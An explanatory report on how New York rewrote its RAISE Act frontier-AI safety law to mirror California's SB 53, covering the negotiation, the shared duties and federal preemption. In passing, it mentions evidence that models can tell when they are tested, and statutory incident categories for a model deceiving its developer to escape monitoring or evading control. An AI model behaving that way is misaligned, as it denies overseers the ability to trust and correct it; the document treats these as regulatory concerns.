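# New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53: How the Two Laws Were Aligned and What That Means for Federal Preemption

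## Background: two state laws and the dispute over federal preemption

The Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) is a New York law on the safety of the most powerful artificial intelligence models. It will take effect on January 1, 2027. California's law on the same subject, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (usually called by its bill number, SB 53), has been in force since January 1, 2026. Both laws require the companies that build these models to publish how they guard against catastrophes and to report serious safety incidents to the state.

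New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and California enacted SB 53, a substantially different law, that September. Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign New York's bill only if the legislature would rewrite most of it on California's model. She signed it in December, a week after President Trump issued an executive order aimed at overriding state AI laws, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025).

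### Frontier models and catastrophic risk

A foundation model is a general-purpose AI model, costly to build, that people can adapt to many tasks. Frontier models are the most capable foundation models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) listed Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1 as examples from March 2025. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so lawmakers use computing power as a stand-in. Under both state laws, a foundation model counts as a frontier model if its training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10^26 computing operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros).

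Many state AI laws deal with harms that are already common, but SB 53 and the RAISE Act mainly address risks for which the evidence is less certain. Bommasani and colleagues based their account of the risks on an international survey by 96 experts, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which sorted them by the strength of the evidence. Scams, sexual deepfakes, biased outputs and privacy violations have clearly happened. The evidence for AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of human control over a model was growing but unsettled, and some experts expected society-wide harm within months while others thought it was decades away. Most of the argument about frontier AI laws, including California's first attempt at one, is about whether to act early and perhaps impose useless rules, or wait for proof and perhaps act too late.

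### From SB 1047 to SB 53

That first attempt was SB 1047, which Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced in February 2024. *The State of State AI Law* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2025) describes it as the first state or national bill to focus specifically on extreme risks from frontier models. It would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to submit safety plans to the state attorney general and keep the ability to switch off any model under their direct control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). They would also have faced new liability if a model caused or materially enabled "critical harms", and cloud providers would have had to monitor their customers' AI development. Critics feared that the shutdown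 rule would hurt open-source development and that the monitoring rule would amount to surveillance.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to regulating models according to their size. He wrote that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, so a law covering only the largest could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill set strict standards for even the most basic uses of a large model, regardless of whether it was used in a high-risk setting. But he maintained that California had a role in regulating AI, and wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act, as long as it was based on evidence.

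To supply the evidence, Newsom asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley to lead a study. Their working group's final report, published on June 17, 2025, took no position on any particular bill. The group recommended a "trust but verify" approach in which companies must publish information about their models and safety practices, employees who raise alarms are protected, outside evaluators have room to test the companies' claims, and reports of harm are collected after release. It considered thresholds imperfect but often necessary, and wanted lawmakers to be able to change them as the technology changed.

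Bommasani and colleagues also described developments since the veto. Google had reported that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model passed an early-warning threshold for help with cyberattacks. Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists, and new evidence showed that models could often tell when someone was testing them. Much of this information came from the companies' own documents, and Phillips-Robins and Singer point out that developers published such documents voluntarily and inconsistently at the time. That is a fair argument for disclosure rules, even for someone who doubts the larger fears.

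In July 2025, Wiener rewrote a pending bill, SB 53, to focus on transparency. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto. *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (Office of the Governor of California, 2025) presents the law as a response to the experts' recommendations.

SB 53 imposes four main duties on frontier developers. Large frontier developers, meaning those with annual revenue above $500 million, must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. Every frontier developer must publish a report with each new frontier model, notify California's Office of Emergency Services of critical safety incidents, and refrain from retaliating against employees who disclose serious dangers. The attorney general can sue for civil penalties. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety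 law?* estimated that the law covers roughly five to eight companies.

The legislature left much of SB 1047 out of SB 53. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* lists the omissions: the shutdown capability, the safety duties that applied before training began, yearly independent audits, and fines of up to 30% of a model's computing cost. The legislature kept the computing threshold despite Newsom's complaint about judging models by their size. The main change was to lighten the duties that apply once a model crosses that threshold.

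### Preemption, floors and ceilings

Under the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution, federal law prevails over state law, and the resulting displacement of state law is called preemption. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2019) distinguishes between express and implied preemption. Preemption is express when a federal statute or regulation explicitly displaces state law, for example through a clause barring state requirements "in addition to, or different than" the federal ones. It is implied when courts infer the displacement from a federal law's structure and purpose.

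Courts draw that inference in two situations. In field preemption, federal regulation is so pervasive, or the federal interest so dominant, that states have no room to regulate the subject, as with nuclear safety. In conflict preemption, a particular state rule conflicts with federal law, either because nobody can obey both or because the state rule obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve. Implied preemption can apply even when a statute contains an express preemption clause. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court held that a clause in a federal car-safety statute did not expressly displace certain state lawsuits, but that the federal scheme displaced them by implication.

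Courts have sometimes presumed that Congress does not mean to displace state law. The Supreme Court has applied this presumption unevenly, and in 2016 the Court stopped applying it to clauses that expressly preempt state law. If Congress put such a clause into an AI statute, the states could not count on judges to read it narrowly.

How much states can regulate depends on whether Congress sets a floor or a ceiling. A federal floor is a minimum that states may exceed, while a ceiling is both a minimum and a maximum. Suppose Congress required developers to report serious incidents within ten days. California allows fifteen days, and New York will allow 72 hours. Under a floor, New York could keep its shorter deadline, but developers in California would have to report sooner to meet the federal one. Under a ceiling, New York could no longer enforce its deadline. A moratorium on state regulation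 goes further, because it blocks state rules even if no federal rule replaces them.

The Senate voted 99 to 1 in the summer of 2025 against a moratorium on state AI regulation, but proposals to preempt state laws have continued. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covered one from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat.

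The general arguments about preemption are much older than AI. Supporters of broad preemption value uniform rules for national markets and the expertise of federal agencies. Opponents value the states' freedom to experiment, and they think state governments answer more directly to their residents. For AI, the argument for uniformity has become the patchwork objection, which holds that differing state laws burden developers so much that one national rule should replace them. New York's decision to adopt most of California's text should test this objection by showing how much of the burden remains, and how strong the case for preemption still is, when two large states require nearly the same things.

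Companies were calling for federal preemption before New York acted. According to Brookings, OpenAI and Google did not oppose SB 53 but stressed that preemption was needed to avoid fragmented state rules. The California working group advised states to align their standards to spare developers needless compliance work, and to leave room for federal action that protects consumers to a comparable degree.

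When Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act, her office said that building on California's framework created "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states". The industry group Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the alignment as a step toward "reducing patchwork policy". Neither statement is evidence that the regulatory burden fell. A third state, Illinois, has since enacted a frontier AI law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

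### How a New York bill can wait, and change after signature

*Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) notes that the RAISE Act passed both houses on June 12, 2025, but did not reach the governor until December. Such delays are common in New York. The state constitution gives the governor ten days, not counting Sundays, to return a bill with objections, starting only when the legislature presents it (New York State Senate, *Action by governor on legislative bills; reconsideration after veto*, 2014). If the governor does nothing in that time while the legislature is in session, the bill becomes law.

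In practice, the governor decides when the legislature sends over a bill. *The Bill Passed*, a guide by the New York good-government group Reinvent Albany, explains that the governor's office calls up bills in small batches over the rest of the year. The Senate's rules set a 45-day limit for sending a bill over, but the limit lapses if the sponsor asks the Senate to hold the bill, and sponsors typically do so until the governor wants it. Bills are held this way partly because there are so many of them (lawmakers passed 805 in 2024, according to City & State (2024)) and partly to allow time for bargaining. Simple bills tend to go first and the most contentious last, sometimes as late as New Year's Eve.

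A New York governor who likes only part of a bill can sign it in exchange for the legislature's agreement to pass a second bill changing it. The second bill is called a chapter amendment because each bill that becomes law is a numbered "chapter" of that year's laws. Reinvent Albany's *Everything You Ever Wanted to Know About “Chapter Amendments”* (2023) gives a hypothetical example. The legislature cuts the limit on campaign contributions from $18,000 to $2,000. The governor dislikes the cut but does not want to be seen vetoing it, and so agrees to sign if the legislature raises the limit to $12,000 in the next session. Until the governor signs that second bill, the legal limit is $2,000.

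The governor, the leaders of both houses, the sponsors and their staffs settle these deals in private. As far as Reinvent Albany could tell, the deals are informal and not legally binding, though the group knew of none that had fallen through. Chapter amendments range from correcting a wrong section number to removing a bill's main provisions.

Chapter amendments are routine. On March 27, 2026, Hochul signed one to a consumer-protection statute, described in Hinshaw's *Governor Hochul Signs Chapter Amendment to the New York FAIR Business Practices* (2026), and another to the RAISE Act. BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* lists the RAISE amendment as chapter 96 of the year's laws. It is one of the more drastic ones, at least in form. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* repeals the whole article that the June 2025 bill had created and replaces it with a new one.

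### Timeline, June 2025 to January 2027

MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) traces the New York bill from passage to the start of the 2026 session. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) covers preparations to enforce it.

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| June 12, 2025 | New York's legislature passes the RAISE Act in its original form | Berman and Oberfield |
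| June 17, 2025 | California's expert working group publishes its final report | Bommasani and colleagues |
| September 29, 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53 | Office of the Governor of California |
| December 19, 2025 | Hochul signs the RAISE Act after agreeing changes with the legislature | MultiState |
| January 1, 2026 | SB 53 takes effect | MultiState |
| Early January 2026 | New York lawmakers introduce the chapter amendment | MultiState |
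| March 27, 2026 | Hochul signs the chapter amendment | BillSponsor |
| November 17, 2026 | New York's attorney general announces a unit to enforce the law | EconoTimes |
| January 1, 2027 | The amended RAISE Act takes effect; large frontier developers must have registered with the state | EconoTimes |

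## How the chapter amendments came about and what New York gave up

### The bill that passed in June 2025

New York's legislature wrote the June 2025 bill before California had a law it could use as a model. The sponsors were two Democrats, Assembly Member Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes. Bores, who has a master's degree in machine learning, said in Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* that AI companies had not kept the safety commitments they made to the White House in 2023. The bill passed the Senate 58 to 1 and the Assembly 119 to 22, according to Longterm Wiki's *S6953B / A6453B*, an unofficial compilation.

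As passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) covered large developers, defined as those that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing for such models. It set no revenue threshold, so it could apply to a company that had built a powerful model but sold nothing. Transformer gave Safe Superintelligence, AI researcher Ilya Sutskever's startup, as a likely example.

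The bill also covered some models made by distillation, which means using a large model or its output to train a smaller one with similar capabilities. A distilled version of a frontier model also counted as a frontier model if the computing used to train it cost more than $5 million. According to Lapowsky, in *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*, the aim was to reach companies such as China's DeepSeek. But the duties applied only to large developers, so a company that distilled models cheaply would have been exempt unless its total spending also passed $100 million.

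The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm", meaning the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damage, that a developer's model caused or materially enabled. The harm had to come either through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from the model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it. If someone else did the damage, it counted against the developer only if the developer's actions were a substantial factor, the misuse was foreseeable, and better design or safeguards could reasonably have prevented or limited the harm.

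Before deploying a frontier model, a large developer would have had to write and publish a safety protocol, put appropriate safeguards in place, and record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. The attorney general could have asked to see the protocol with almost nothing blacked out. The developer would also have had to report safety incidents within 72 hours, even if nobody had been hurt. The theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) would have counted as an incident if it gave demonstrable evidence that critical harm had become more likely.

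The bill's most distinctive rule was a ban on deploying a frontier model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) listed this first among the differences from SB 53. "Deploying" included a company's own use of a model, except for purposes such as development and testing. The attorney general could seek up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for later ones, as well as a court order to stop them.

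The bill put to the vote did not require yearly independent audits, though some accounts say it did, including DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), a client alert from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. The audit requirement was in an earlier version, the "A print", which the New York State Senate also publishes. That version also barred developers from retaliating against employees who warned of serious risks, with penalties of up to $10,000 per employee. Neither provision is in the "B print", which replaced the A print on June 9, three days before the vote, according to Plural Policy's *S 6953* (2025).

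The governor's amendment therefore removed neither. On whistleblowers, Bores told MultiState that New York's labor law already covered most or all of the same conduct. SB 53 protects whistleblowers, so New York could have gained that protection by copying the law in full, but the amended RAISE Act has no such section.

### Lobbying and the December negotiation

Industry groups had lobbied against the bill in the legislature and lost. By November they were pressing Hochul to reject it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025). The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz backs one of them, the American Innovators Network. Transformer found that the network had signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 that year and had spent more than $100,000 on digital ads against the RAISE Act and other New York bills. Its Google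 ads about the RAISE Act had appeared more than 6 million times.

The bill also had plenty of support. Of 79 letters legislators received about it, 73 were in favor, and polls found that 84% of New Yorkers backed it, according to the San Francisco Public Press (2026). More than 150 parents signed a letter to Hochul that The Tech Oversight Project (2025), an advocacy group, helped organize.

Much of the argument was about the deployment ban. Lobbyists told Hochul that it was vague and could stifle innovation, according to WSKG's *Gov. Kathy Hochul wants to soften New York’s AI bill* (2025). Bores replied that a company should not release a model if its own tests showed an unreasonable risk. He compared the AI companies to tobacco firms, which were the first to know that cigarettes cause cancer but kept selling them.

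The ban was broader than this defense of it, because it applied whenever deployment would create an unreasonable risk, regardless of what the developer's tests had found. Ranjit Singh of the think tank Data & Society told Transformer that much would depend on how the attorney general interpreted "reasonable". The lobbyists had a fair point about uncertainty, but lawmakers could have addressed much of it by tying a narrower ban to a developer's own test results.

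After California enacted SB 53 in September, opponents of the RAISE Act could ask New York to copy that law instead of asking only for a veto. Julie Samuels, the president of Tech:NYC, told WSKG that California's law was workable and that copying it would create "a de facto national standard". Bores called SB 53 a good first step for other states to build on. Both sides agreed that New York should take account of SB 53, but the sponsors wanted to go beyond its requirements and the industry did not.

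Both sides also raised money for Hochul's 2026 reelection campaign. The San Francisco Public Press, citing the *New York Times*, reported that Bores co-hosted an October event that raised nearly $250,000. Dayen, the executive editor of *The American Prospect*, reported that Tech:NYC and the investor Ron Conway, who opposed the bill, had held fundraisers.

In December, a super PAC called Leading the Future began running ads against Bores, a candidate for Congress. Its backers, including Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had pledged $100 million for the midterm elections. A source who had seen Hochul's proposed changes told Lapowsky that the super PAC had probably scared the governor. Hochul's spokesperson said donations had no effect on government decisions. Hochul had taken money from both camps, so the donations alone cannot explain which one she favored.

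The bill reached Hochul on December 9, and she responded the same day with a marked-up copy in which she crossed out the entire text and replaced it with language taken almost word for word from SB 53. The first reports relied on anonymous sources, but City & State's *Hochul and legislative leaders play game of chicken with AI regulations* (2025) and Bloomberg Government's *NY’s Hochul Seeks Narrower AI Regulatory Bill Opposed by Tech* (2025) described the proposal in similar terms after both outlets had seen it. According to Lapowsky's sources, Tech:NYC, one of the main industry groups, had told lawmakers that it preferred some of the June bill's wording to California's. If so, Hochul's opening offer gave up more than the group had asked for.

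The sponsors' side understood the redline as a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Legislative leaders would not accept an exact copy of California's law, and City & State reported that a veto looked likely unless Hochul changed her position. The leaders had good reason to resist. The largest developers already had to comply with SB 53 in California, so an identical New York law would mainly have let a second attorney general enforce the same duties. One of Lapowsky's sources saw little difference between signing that version and vetoing the bill.

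President Trump signed his executive order against state AI laws two days after the redline. Hochul acknowledged that the order was part of her decision-making, according to WSKG, but said it would be "devastating" for states to lose the ability to protect their citizens. Gounardes used the order to argue against her proposal, writing in a post that Fox News quoted that New York could lead on AI safety or "cave" to the same companies that were pushing Trump's ban.

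The two sides reached a deal in the week of the December 19 deadline. According to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025), they kept Hochul's text as the base, and the sponsors negotiated additions. The sponsors won back the 72-hour deadline, which also applies when a developer reasonably believes an incident has occurred. Developers would have to describe "in detail" how they "handle" risks, rather than only how they "approach" them, as in Hochul's version. The sponsors also secured a new office in the Department of Financial Services with power to write rules, and higher fines for repeat violations.

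| Provision | June 2025 bill | Hochul's proposal, according to Lapowsky and Dayen | Amended RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers with the main duties | More than $100 million spent on computing for frontier models | Annual revenue above $500 million | Annual revenue above $500 million |
| Distilled models | Covered if computing cost more than $5 million | No specific coverage | No specific coverage |
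| Deploying a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Banned | No ban | No ban |
| Usual deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

### The signature and the rewrite

Hochul signed the bill on December 19 and issued an approval memo with it. In a passage quoted by Berman and Oberfield, she objected that the bill would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". She added that she and the legislature had agreed on "certain clarifications". In the passage that DWT reproduces, these are published frameworks with standardized criteria, incident reports within 72 hours, and a new state office to receive the reports. That passage does not mention the end of the deployment ban or the cut in fines, which are larger changes than "clarifications"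 suggests.

Hochul also wrote that if an outside party had modified a model, the developer's incident report could describe the limits of what the developer knew. The bill that carried out the deal, S8828 (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026), has no such provision. It does let a large developer argue in court that someone else was responsible for a harm.

Bores's version of the bill, A9449, appeared on January 6, 2026, and Gounardes introduced S8828 two days later. The same day, Governor Newsom said in a speech that New York had "adopted our approach", according to the San Francisco Public Press. By January 20, S8828 had passed a vote 19 to 0, apparently in the Senate Rules Committee, according to FastDemocracy's *Relates to transparency and safety requirements for developers of artificial intelligence models* (2026). BillSponsor's record shows the full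 Senate passed it on January 28 and the Assembly on March 11.

The amendment, S8828, was slightly late. Hochul had signed the June text itself, which was to take effect 90 days later, on March 19. Gounardes's communications director, Billy Richling, told the San Francisco Public Press that the state would not be doing its job if it missed that date. But the legislature did not send S8828 to Hochul until March 20, and she signed it on March 27. The June bill, including its deployment ban and $30 million fines, therefore appears to have been in force for about eight days. This probably made no practical difference, because the amendment moved the law's effective date to January 1, 2027.

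The article that S8828 enacted is more than twice as long as the one it repealed. It keeps a few parts of the June bill, including the 72-hour reporting deadline, an exemption for university research, and the restriction to models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York. Like the June bill, the new article gives private citizens no right to sue under it.

New York also gave up provisions that drew less attention than the deployment ban. Developers no longer have to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and the attorney general no longer has an explicit right to see the full safety protocol on request. The penalties section now provides only for fines, whereas the June bill also allowed the attorney general to seek court orders. Without the ban or that power, the state has no direct way under the amended law to stop a developer from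 releasing a model that the developer's own tests show to be dangerous, though the developer would have to publish a summary of its risk assessment.

Incident reporting also changed a great deal, even though the deadline stayed the same. The San Francisco Public Press describes the change, mostly accurately, as a move from early warning to documenting disasters afterward. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident in the amended law require death, injury or other harm to have occurred. The theft of model weights, for example, counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury. The fourth kind doesn't require harm. A developer must report a model that deceives it to escape monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

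Some critics overstated how much New York would give up by changing the law's coverage. One of Lapowsky's sources said that Hochul's proposal "let China off the hook", but even the June bill might not have covered a company that distilled models cheaply. The revenue test exempts startups from the safety framework requirement, but, as under SB 53, a startup that trains a frontier model must still publish a report on it and notify the state of critical safety incidents.

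California's text made the amended law stricter than the June bill in a few respects. The amended law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, about half the earlier number, and covers harm from a model that evades human control even if no crime or weapon is involved. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of the risks they find in using their models internally. None of these additions replaces the power to keep a dangerous model off the market.

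### Coordination or weakening?

Nearly everyone involved called the result a success. Hochul wrote on X that New York was "setting the national standard for strong, sensible AI regulation". Gounardes told City & State that the state had passed the strongest law in the country, and Bores said that the sponsors had proved SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety". The sponsors' joint announcement, the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), lists the ways the law exceeded California's but does not mention the coming rewrite or what the sponsors had given up.

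Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that OpenAI and Anthropic also expressed support. Both told the *New York Times* that similar laws in two large states were good for AI policy overall. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, called the combination "a big step in the right direction" but said a single federal standard would still be best.

Advocacy groups welcomed the signing, some more guardedly than others. The Tech Oversight Project called it a victory over the technology industry and did not mention the rewrite. Travis Hall of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Andrews that the New York and California laws were "the starting point, not the finish line".

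By January, Gounardes was more candid about the compromise, telling the San Francisco Public Press that the sponsors had felt heavy pressure from venture capitalists during the negotiation and that Hochul's office had insisted on California's approach to incident reporting. "We could not get them to see our point of view on that," he said. He added that he was happy with where the sponsors had ended up but planned to come back to the issue.

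These accounts support two readings of the deal. One is that New York coordinated with California so that developers would not face two unrelated sets of rules. The other is that Hochul wanted a weaker bill and used California's law for the text.

The first reading is partly right. If two states use the same definitions and ask for the same documents, a company can prepare one safety framework for both. The June bill would have required a separate protocol, with a different definition of catastrophe, from a differently defined group of companies. Hochul's rewrite removed most of that duplication. But New York adopted California's text on its own. None of these accounts describes California officials as taking part, so "coordination" overstates what happened.

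Alignment with SB 53 did not require New York to drop the deployment ban. SB 53 has no rule about which models a company may release, so a developer could have obeyed both laws by following New York's. Alignment gave even less reason to lower the fines, because a company that complies pays no fine whether the maximum is $1 million or $30 million, and higher fines create no extra paperwork. The negotiators also did not treat uniformity as essential, since they kept New York's shorter reporting deadline and added an office that California does not have.

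A defender of the deal could reply that the ban would have affected people well beyond New York. If companies prefer to release a model nationwide or not at all, one state's view of "unreasonable risk" could determine which models the whole country gets to use. This objection is serious, but it is about who should decide whether a model is safe enough to release, and it would apply just as much if New York were the only state with an AI law.

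Earlier lobbying had also shaped the California text that New York copied. In the weeks before SB 53 passed, after technology lobbyists objected to earlier drafts, California lawmakers cut its fines, narrowed its whistleblower protections, relaxed its incident reporting and removed third-party audits, according to the San Francisco Public Press. One late change limited the reporting of stolen model weights to thefts that cause death or injury. Gounardes had written New York's bill to avoid that loophole, but the chapter amendments added it.

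The same article goes too far in calling the two laws nearly indistinguishable in effect. Its figure of a 95% match with California's wording covers only the industry-friendly provisions New York borrowed, so it omits much of what the sponsors won back. Still, the second reading explains more of what happened. The wish for common rules can explain the shared definitions and documents, but not the loss of the deployment ban or a 90% cut in the maximum fines.

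## What the two laws now share

When New York rewrote the RAISE Act, it adopted California's definitions and most of its paperwork requirements. Long stretches of wording are identical in sections 1420 to 1422 of New York's General Business Law and sections 22757.11 to 22757.13 of California's Business and Professions Code. *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a comparison by the law firm Cooley, describes the rules for safety frameworks as "copied from" California's law and the definition of a frontier model as "lifted nearly verbatim".

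### Models, companies and catastrophes

Both laws define a foundation model as one that is trained on broad data, designed for general output, and adaptable to many different tasks. It becomes a frontier model when it passes a threshold of 10^26 operations, counting the original training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and other material modifications. Cooley points out that work after the main training run can therefore push a model over the threshold.

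A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts to train a frontier model. The $500 million test for large frontier developers counts the company's revenue from any business in the previous calendar year, plus that of its affiliates, such as parent companies and companies under the same control. A small AI lab owned by a big corporation therefore counts as large, even though an independent lab with an equally powerful model may not.

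Most of the duties depend on the definition of catastrophic risk. The risk must be foreseeable and material, and it must be a risk that the developer's model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must be doing one of three things:

- giving expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
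- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

The definition is narrower than it may seem. Thousands of small frauds totaling $2 billion would probably not count, because they are not a single incident. A billion-dollar hack also seems to fall outside the definition if a gang closely directs the model, because humans are overseeing the attack. If the same gang used the model to make a nerve agent, human oversight would not exclude the case.

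Both laws also explicitly exclude three kinds of risk: information that people can find in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, lawful activity by the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute. Under the first exclusion, a developer can't excuse its model by pointing to a competitor's. A fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as property damage.

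Developers must report four kinds of critical safety incident. The first two are unauthorized access to a model's weights (including altering or stealing them) and loss of control of a model, if either causes death or bodily injury. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, even if no harm results.

### What developers must publish and report

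A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework. In both states it has to cover the same ten topics:

1. building national, international and industry standards into the framework
2. setting thresholds for when a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk
3. reducing the risks that the assessments identify
4. reviewing the assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company
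5. using third parties to assess the risks and the safeguards
6. updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model needs a new public report
7. protecting unreleased model weights from tampering and theft
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
9. making sure through internal governance that the company carries all this out
10. managing risks from internal use, including a model that gets around oversight

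Neither law sets a minimum level of safety on any of these topics, so for now developers choose their own thresholds and safeguards. But a large developer that breaks its own framework also breaks the law, which makes its promises enforceable and gives companies a reason to promise little. California announced next steps toward mandatory standards in November 2026, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

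Large developers must review their frameworks at least once a year. If they materially change one, they have 30 days to publish the new version and justify the change. The 30 days appear to start when the developer makes the change, so it could relax a safeguard and release a model before explaining why.

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must give the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on its use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the role of outside evaluators, and the other steps they took to follow their frameworks. A system card or model card, which developers commonly publish with a new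 model, satisfies the requirement if it contains this information.

Both laws define "deploying" a model as making it available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. A company therefore doesn't need a transparency report for a model it keeps to itself. Large developers must instead send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The summaries go to the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) in California and will go to the new office within the Department of Financial Services (the DFS office) in New York.

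No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers also must not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. A developer has a defense only if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable under the circumstances, so an honest but unreasonable statement can still be a violation.

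Developers may black out parts of their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe and justify what they removed, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years.

| Shared duty | Other frontier developers | Large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a transparency report with each model | Basic facts | Basic facts and risk summaries |
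| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes |
| Make no materially false statements | About catastrophic risk | About catastrophic risk and the framework |
| Justify redactions and keep the originals | Yes | Yes |
| Publish, follow and review a framework | No | Yes |
| Send summaries of risk from internal use | No | Yes |
| Fines for breaking these duties | No | Yes |

The last row weakens much of the middle column, because both penalty clauses apply only to large frontier developers. A startup that released a frontier model without publishing a transparency report would break both laws, but neither attorney general could fine it under them. The California Legislature can't have meant these duties as suggestions, because elsewhere in *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) it wrote "encouraged, but not required" when it wanted something voluntary. It seems to have created binding obligations for smaller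 developers with no fine to enforce them, and New York copied the arrangement.

A dispute over OpenAI shows how the duties of large developers can overlap. In September 2026 the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, said that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, but had not done so for its latest models (Forlini, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, 2026). Breaking that commitment would violate SB 53 if it was part of OpenAI's framework. Omitting a summary of a completed assessment from a transparency report would be a separate violation. From January 2027, the same conduct could also violate New York's law.

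### Traces of copying

The legislative findings, which explain why lawmakers passed each law, show that New York's text came from California's. Each legislature declared that its state was "leading the world in artificial intelligence innovation and research", and credited "companies large and small" and the state's "remarkable" universities. Both also listed wildfire forecasting and prevention among the benefits of AI, though wildfires are a more obvious concern for California.

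New York's ten findings all have close counterparts among California's sixteen. Of the six that New York left out, two refer to California's expert working group or its report and one is about whistleblowers. Another two are that the law should avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier and that those companies' models may someday be dangerous enough to need further legislation. New York also cut California's examples of catastrophic risk, which were AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control.

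New York's confidentiality clause contains a cross-reference that looks like a leftover from SB 53. SB 53 puts the duty to submit summaries about internal use in its transparency section, and its confidentiality clause cites that section. New York moved the duty to its reporting section, 1422, but the confidentiality clause in the New York State Senate's text still cites the transparency section, 1421. Someone seeking the summaries under New York's public records law could argue that the exemption doesn't cover them. That argument would probably fail, because section 1421 requires the framework to cover assessments of risk from internal use, and a judge could read the clause as protecting reports of those assessments.

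New York also dropped California's two "encouraged, but not required" sentences, which urged developers to match or exceed industry best practice in their disclosures and to report incidents involving models below the frontier threshold. Dropping them did not change developers' obligations.

### Same text, different readers

Courts in the two states could interpret identical wording differently, because each state's highest court has the final say on its own statutes and neither has to follow the other. Courts often presume that a legislature borrowing another state's statute also accepts the interpretations that state's courts have already given it. That presumption won't help much here, because SB 53 had been in force for less than three months when Hochul signed the amendment. California's experience may still be influential. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that the state's choices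 in implementing SB 53 will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad.

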